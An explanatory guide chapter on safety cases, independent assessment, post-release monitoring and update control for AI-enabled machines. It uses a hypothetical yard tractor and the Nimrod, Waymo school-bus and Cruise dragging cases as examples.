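*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, by the inquiry's chairman, Haddon-Cave (2017), describes how the aircraft's manufacturers wrote the safety case under contract. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its base took part, and few of them knew the case existed. When officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, forty percent of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or poorly controlled. The inquiry's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF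 Nimrod Xv230*, blames a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

Critics say safety cases are written to persuade. Haddon-Cave found that writers of military safety cases tended to argue that equipment was safe instead of examining why it might not be, and often gave customers the answer they wanted. He also cites the safety researcher Tim Kelly's description of the "apologetic safety case", in which the writers explain away a defect to avoid a redesign. In an apologetic case for the tractor, they might admit that the detector misses people in rain at night but dismiss the problem because those conditions are rare.

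Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable, and recommends arguing that "the risks are controlled" rather than that the system is safe. He wanted to rename them "risk cases" and give operators and maintainers a major role in writing them. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name. The name probably matters less than who writes the case, because yard staff know where people take shortcuts between trailers and an outside consultant may not.

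The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance for inspectors now warn against the same failings. It is harder to establish whether safety cases generally make systems safer. *Safety Cases*, a paper on how to evaluate the method, still asks under what circumstances, and to what extent, safety cases meet the needs they are supposed to serve.

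### Independent challenge

An independent assessor is the usual safeguard against biased authors, but the assessor also needs access to the evidence, enough skill and time to challenge it, and the authority to withhold approval. Independence was not enough in the Nimrod case. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* quotes the inquiry's finding that the company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

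One way to make the challenge rigorous is to ask the assessor for a counter-case, the strongest available argument that the tractor is unsafe. The assessor should also check the tractor in operation, which means standing in the yard on a wet night and watching whether it parks. Haddon-Cave quotes a witness at an earlier rail inquiry who complained that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what happened in practice.

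In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) favour assessors from outside the development team because they have fewer conflicts of interest, though they may have less access to data. Their method includes interviews with everyone involved and a scale for rating the work at each stage. They tried it, with encouraging results, on a document-tagging tool and a housing allocation tool, neither of which controls a machine.

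Research on auditing AI within a complete system is also immature. Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 studies, most of which only proposed a method. They compared the studies against three conditions that aerospace audits meet: an independent external auditor, a recognised standard or certification scheme, and system-level evidence about system-level risks. The studies met the third condition because Davis and colleagues had selected them for it, but most had no independent external auditor, and fewer than 5 percent cited an established standard. Only four covered robots. One study was presented as an audit of systems for classifying melanoma but measured only the model's performance.

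The review excluded ISO and IEEE standards and may under-represent work in industry, so actual practice may be better than the published research suggests. Still, an integrator can't assume that an "AI audit" covers how the detector works with the brakes. The contract with the assessor should name the functional safety standard for the machine and the system tests the assessor will witness.

### Who signs, and how much risk remains

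In the tractor example, the integrator's managing director signs the safety case and the assessor gives a separate opinion. IEC 61508 requires the assessor to be more independent at higher integrity levels, ranging from an independent person to an independent organisation. The reforms described in *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) included an independent airworthiness authority and a new structure of duty holders. Britain's Ministry of Defence tells projects to work out early which safety approvals they need, because each approving authority will want information from the safety case.

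The person who signs accepts the residual risk, the risk that remains after all the safeguards. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to judge this risk acceptable, but does not fully determine the principles for that judgment. The paper also argues that likelihood and severity are not enough to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The integrator should therefore set its own criterion before it sees the test results.

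A rate per million hours means little to most directors, so the engineer should convert it into expected accidents. At the limit of one collision per million hours, a fleet of 20 tractors each working 5,000 hours a year would hit someone about once every ten years. With 200 tractors, it would happen about once a year. The signed acceptance should therefore state how many tractors and operating hours it covers.

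Meeting the limit may not be enough, because British safety practice expects companies to make risk as low as reasonably practicable. If a cheap fence would halve the number of encounters, the integrator and the operator would need a good reason not to build it. They should also consult the people who work in the yard, who bear the risk while the companies receive most of the savings.

### Four possible decisions

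| Decision | When it fits | Example from the tractor |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The evidence supports every claim throughout the operating domain | Both safeguards meet their limits in all weather |
| Accept with restrictions | The system fails in conditions that it can reliably recognise and avoid | The detector fails in night rain, which sensors can detect |
| Return for evidence | The evidence is too weak to show whether a claim is true | The test includes only 30 encounters on wet evenings |
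| Refuse | A claim is false and no practical restriction or redesign makes the risk acceptable | Both safeguards miss crouching workers in all weather |

The last two decisions are easy to confuse. Returning a case for more tests makes sense when the miss rate is unknown. If tests have already shown that the rate is too high, further testing only gives the supplier another chance to pass by luck.

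The illustrative tractor qualifies for acceptance with restrictions. The acceptance has to define night rain by a measured light level and rainfall rate, because "bad weather" leaves too much to the site manager's judgment. The tractor must enforce the rule itself, and nobody in the yard should be able to switch the check off, because people would probably ignore a restriction found only in the manual on a wet night with trailers waiting. After the rain stops, the tractor should stay parked until the image check confirms that the lens is clear.

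If encounters are spread evenly over working hours, the restriction keeps the tractor idle for about a fifth of its winter shifts. The operator should agree to this before buying the tractor, because an operator who finds out later will press the integrator to relax the rule.

### Testing whether the decision-maker understands

A director can sign a sound assurance case without understanding it. Barrett and colleagues think this is becoming more likely, because companies are under pressure to decide quickly and AI tools can produce coherent documents that nobody has thought through. They propose that the decision-maker write a personal understanding statement, a small assurance case for the claim "My understanding is sufficient to make this decision."

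The statement covers the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision and its consequences, and why this is the right decision to be considering. For each of these, the decision-maker has to show the ability to reason through it, explain it, predict the effect of changes, challenge it and say how it might need revising. The tractor's managing director might face questions like these:

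| Ability | Question | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | Why does the tractor park in night rain? | The detector misses too many people, and the lidar stop isn't good enough alone |
| Predict | What if encounters become five times as frequent? | The permitted miss rate falls to 1 in 50,000, so the present evidence is no longer sufficient |
| Challenge | The detector's yearly average is 0.6 percent, below its 1 percent limit. Why keep the rain check? | The average hides a miss rate of 10 percent on wet nights |

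The last question gives the director a plausible but faulty argument, which is one of the tests Barrett and colleagues suggest. Another is to have the director defend the case without an AI tool.

Directors can rely on a specialist for what they don't understand themselves, if they know what part the specialist's work plays in the case and can justify trusting it. They also keep a list of what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. The managing director doesn't need to know how the neural network represents a person, but should find out before signing whether the rain sensor detects sleet, because the restriction depends on that sensor.

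Barrett and colleagues devised such tests for their fictional robot company but have not yet tried them on a decision-maker. A director could rehearse the answers, and someone independent would have to judge them. Even so, it would have taken only a few minutes to ask the people who signed the Nimrod case which risks were still open.

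## Keeping the system acceptable after release

The managing director accepted the yard tractor for use in one yard, with one version of the detector and a rate of one encounter per 100 hours. These conditions rarely last. The integrator sells more tractors, workers find new shortcuts between the trailers, and the supplier retrains its model. The integrator therefore has to notice when a claim in the assurance case stops being true, preferably before an accident happens.

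### Attaching measurements to claims

UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators (SPIs) to check whether a system remains acceptable after release. An SPI is a measurement with a threshold and, unlike an ordinary performance figure such as trailers moved per shift, it is tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false or at least in doubt, even if nobody has been hurt. The company then has to find the cause, which may lie in the training data, the tests or the way people run the machine.

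Suppose the integrator now has 50 tractors in several yards, each running 6,000 hours a year. Together they have about 3,000 encounters a year, or 250 a month. Its indicators might look like this:

| Claim | Indicator | Threshold | Who watches | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People enter the path once per 100 hours | Encounters across the fleet | 300 in a month | Operators | Separate the walkways; the integrator recalculates the permitted miss rate |
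| The detector misses at most 1 person in 100 | Lidar stops for people the camera missed | 6 in a month | Integrator | Review the recordings, then restrict or replace the detector |
| The two safeguards together miss almost nobody | Person within a metre of a moving tractor | 1 event | Operators | Park that tractor until the integrator has investigated |
| The rain and light check parks the tractor in time | Driving during night rain, according to a separate weather station | 2 percent of night-rain hours | Integrator | Park the fleet at night until the check works |
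| The tractor runs the accepted model and settings | Identity of the installed files | Any mismatch | The tractor itself | Refuse to start |

The lidar also stops for cardboard boxes, so each time the channels disagree, someone has to look at the recording and decide whether the object was a person. The count of disagreements also omits people whom both channels missed, so the near-miss indicator needs a different source, such as fixed cameras in the yard and reports from staff.

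Some near misses do not appear in the machine's own records. *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (Dietterich, 2025) gives the example of a car that must keep two metres away from pedestrians. If a pedestrian sees it coming and jumps aside, the car records that it kept its distance. To find such cases, a reviewer has to ask what would have happened if the person had kept walking. Dietterich says that AI still needs methods for doing this automatically. On the tractor, a crude version would project each person's path forward from a second or two earlier and flag any that meets the tractor's path.

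Engineers can also watch for drift, a change in the inputs or outputs from those seen in development. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) recommends this for aircraft, but finds that practical guidance for the operating phase remains vague or leaves the work to developers and operators. A drift alarm shows that the images have changed, but not that the detector now misses more people, so engineers usually respond by staging encounters in the new conditions to check.

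Dietterich includes budget cuts and staff reductions among the disturbances that a safety organisation must detect and correct. If the person who reviews the lidar stops moves to another project, the monthly count of misses falls to zero even if the system has not improved. The integrator should monitor both the number of recordings reviewed and the number of misses.

### How long a worse miss rate takes to show

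If the detector misses exactly the permitted 1 person in 100, the fleet should record an average of 2.5 camera misses a month. If the rate doubles, the average rises to 5. But five misses in one month is weak evidence that the rate has changed, because the old rate would produce five or more in about one month out of nine.

When misses are independent and their expected number is μ, the probability of at least c misses is

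P(X ≥ c) = 1 − Σ e^(−μ) · μᵏ / k!, for k from 0 to c − 1

The table gives the lowest alarm level at which a detector that still misses 1 in 100 would trigger the alarm no more than 5 percent of the time.

| Counting period | Expected at 1% | Expected at 2% | Alarm level | False alarm | Chance of catching the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.5 | 5 | 6 | 4.2% | 38% |
| 2 months | 5 | 10 | 10 | 3.2% | 54% |
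| 4 months | 10 | 20 | 16 | 4.9% | 84% |
| 6 months | 15 | 30 | 23 | 3.3% | 92% |

The integrator therefore needs about four months to have a good chance of noticing a doubling. If the lidar stop still fails independently in 1 percent of the roughly 1,000 encounters the fleet has in that time, the expected number of collisions rises from 0.1 to 0.2. A four-month delay may be tolerable for a doubling but not for a tenfold increase, although the monthly count would show that almost at once.

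Running the same test on collisions instead would take about 33 years, because at the permitted rate the fleet has only 0.3 a year. Local problems are also slow to show up in the data. If the miss rate doubles only in a yard with five tractors, the fleet's average hardly changes, and collecting 1,000 encounters in that yard takes 40 months.

Measurements from every encounter give earlier warning. Suppose the detector usually first reports a person at 12 metres, with a standard deviation of 3 metres. A week's 58 encounters give the average to within a standard error of about 0.4 metres, so a drop of one metre would stand out within a week or two. The integrator still has to show that later detections go with more misses, and an unchanged average could hide a few people whom the detector reports far too late. An alarm of this kind should prompt an investigation, but it is too indirect to prove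 that the detector has become unacceptable.

### Waymo and the school buses

An update can introduce a dangerous fault through a feature it doesn't change. Waymo described one such case in a recall filing for its robotaxis, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had features to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as obstructing it, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

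| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the release widely |
| 22 September | A car passes a bus in the first known case, which Waymo's field monitoring finds |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides on an urgent software fix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |

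The monitoring worked fairly well. In October engineers noticed that cars were passing buses more often and traced the cause. But more than six weeks passed between the first known event and the first installation of the fix. The filing does not mention a return to the earlier release or a restriction around school buses in the meantime. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. NHTSA opened its own investigation because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

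*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had documented 23 violations by late January 2026, some of them after the recall. One took place on 12 January, eight weeks after Waymo had finished installing the fix. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped correctly and asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

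This failure led to the same hazard in a different way. The fix may have worked exactly as intended, since the car did stop and wait, but the claim that matters is that the car doesn't pass a stopped school bus. An indicator attached to that claim would count the January event, but one attached to the software fault would not.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because schools close for the summer, someone has to record and report a violation before a citation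 is issued, and even the first known event didn't lead to one.

Waymo could offer stronger evidence. Its safety chief told CBS News (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*) that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. By the zero-failure calculation, about 3,000 encounters without a violation would support an upper limit of 1 violation per 1,000 encounters, and the fleet could collect that many in a week or two. Outside reviewers would have to check the count. As of November 2026, the available record doesn't establish that the update removed the hazard.

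### Accepting an update

The integrator should classify an update by what it can affect. A new colour on the supervisor's screen may need only a quick check, but a single line of code that lets camera data override lidar data needs a new hazard analysis. The integrator should always treat retraining as a change that can affect safety.

The next step is to go through the assurance case and mark the evidence that no longer applies. The table shows how this might work for the tractor.

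| Change | Evidence that usually survives | Evidence to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector | Hazard analysis, brake tests, tests of the lidar alone | Miss rates in every condition, joint tests with the lidar, timing on the tractor's computer |
| New detection threshold | The same, plus the training records | Miss rates, joint tests and needless stops |
| New camera | Hazard analysis, brake tests, tests of the lidar alone | Calibration, dirt tests, all detector and joint tests |
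| New yard | Results for conditions that both yards share | Operating domain, hazards, encounter rate, mix of conditions |

Regression tests identify cases that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. Both versions should process the same recordings, none of which the supplier has used for training. Suppose the old detector misses 10 people in 1,000 recorded encounters and the new one misses 6. The new one finds 9 of the 10 people the old one missed, but it misses 5 whom the old one found, all wearing hoods. The new detector therefore misses fewer people overall but is less safe for workers wearing hoods.

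Even the improvement might be due to chance. The two versions gave different results for 14 people, and if they were equally good, there would still be a 21 percent chance that the new one was right about at least 9 of them. Recordings also can't show how the whole tractor behaves, because a different braking decision changes what the camera records next. The integrator still has to repeat the staged acceptance test after the regression test.

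A staged release limits the harm from faults that the tests missed. The new detector can first run in shadow mode on all 50 tractors while the old one stays in control, which gives 250 paired results a month at little extra risk. It can then take control of five tractors, which together have only about 25 encounters a month. A month without a miss on those five rules out only gross faults. Over 25 encounters, a detector that misses 1 person in 10 has a 93 percent chance of missing at least one, but a detector that misses 2 in 100 has only a 40 percent chance.

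The integrator also needs to be able to roll back an update. It should keep the previous model and its settings, test that they still work with the rest of the current software, and decide in advance which signals will trigger a rollback. If the previous model contains the fault that the update was meant to fix, rolling back may be worse than keeping the update, and the integrator can narrow the operating domain instead. Waymo did this after its cars drove into floodwater, tightening the weather limits on its service and updating its maps while it developed a permanent remedy (NHTSA, 2026).

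### Agreeing changes in advance

If every retraining required a full new approval, a manufacturer might leave a known weakness in place for months. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, offers predetermined change control plans to avoid this delay. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later.

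A plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second, a modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against fixed criteria and install it. The third, an impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol.

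The device must keep its intended use, and a change outside the plan has to go through the ordinary regulatory process. A retrained model that fails the agreed criteria can't be released under the plan either. The manufacturer runs the tests itself, so the regulator normally doesn't see the results for each update before the update reaches patients.

The tractor's integrator and supplier could use the same idea in their contract. It might allow retraining on new images of crouching workers if the threshold and camera stay the same, the detector passes 299 new encounters in every permitted condition, and it performs no worse for any group of workers in the regression test. The assessor would review this plan once and check samples of the later updates.

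Such a plan works only for consequences that somebody has foreseen. A plausible entry such as "better prediction of other road users" might well have covered Waymo's August 2025 release, but the protocol would have protected the children in Austin only if it had tested the new predictions together with the old feature for getting out of a bus's way.

### Cruise and what happens after a collision

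Monitoring and reporting matter most just after an accident, when the machine may be damaged or have incorrect information about its own state. On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her in front of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that it then classified the accident as a side collision and began to pull over with her pinned underneath. It dragged her 20 feet, and she survived with severe injuries.

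Exponent, an engineering consultancy hired by Cruise, found that the car failed to detect the pedestrian's location, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and was wrong about its own position (Carrier Management (2024)). The car was already in the lane next to the kerb and did not need to pull over. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked her, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Exponent found nothing wrong with the sensors.

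Here, pulling over caused further injury, although it is a reasonable fallback after a minor bump. Behaviour after a collision therefore needs its own hazard analysis. The tractor should stay still after any contact until a person has looked underneath it, because the evidence that it is safe to move would come from sensors that may have just failed.

By the next morning, Cruise's leaders and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Luu, summarising the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation, says they planned to disclose it by playing the full video. But according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*, Cruise didn't point out the dragging in words, and technical problems kept some officials from seeing it in the video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October,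 partly because Cruise hadn't disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise acknowledges this in its statement.

Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise had also hired, wrote in January 2024 that the evidence so far did not establish an intention to mislead. The legal scholar Smith (2024) notes that Cruise did mention the dragging in its 30-day report to NHTSA. In the criminal case, however, Cruise admitted in November 2024 that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the US Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The deferred prosecution agreement lasts three years (Claims Journal, 2024), until late 2027. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

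An integrator can prevent part of this with a simple report form that requires a written description of what the machine did before, during and after the first contact. The person who signs the form should have watched the whole recording.

### Who reports and who can order a stop

In the United States, a standing order from NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. When a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). In the EU, the AI Act and the planned machinery rules will also require reports of serious incidents.

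Few of the people who notice a problem can order a stop. The Austin school district asked Waymo to suspend service while school buses were running, and said that Waymo refused. The NTSB can investigate and make recommendations, and NHTSA can investigate and press for a recall. A state that issues permits can act faster. On 11 November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after they had repeatedly entered construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that the latest incidents came despite an earlier restriction and corrective actions. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has effectively corrected the problem. Waymo then stopped freeway service across the country, and on 20 November it was still working on a remedy for closed lanes, according to The Straits Times'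 *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026).

A tractor on private ground needs no permit from a motor vehicle department, but workplace regulators often have similar powers. In Britain, for example, a safety inspector can issue a notice that immediately prohibits dangerous work.

The companies shouldn't wait for a regulator. Anyone in the yard should be able to stop a tractor, the site manager should be able to stop all the tractors there, and the integrator's chief engineer should be able to stop the whole fleet. Restarting should be harder than stopping. After a serious event, the chief engineer should sign the restart and explain in writing why the claim that failed is true again. The site manager should not be able to overrule that decision, even with trailers waiting.
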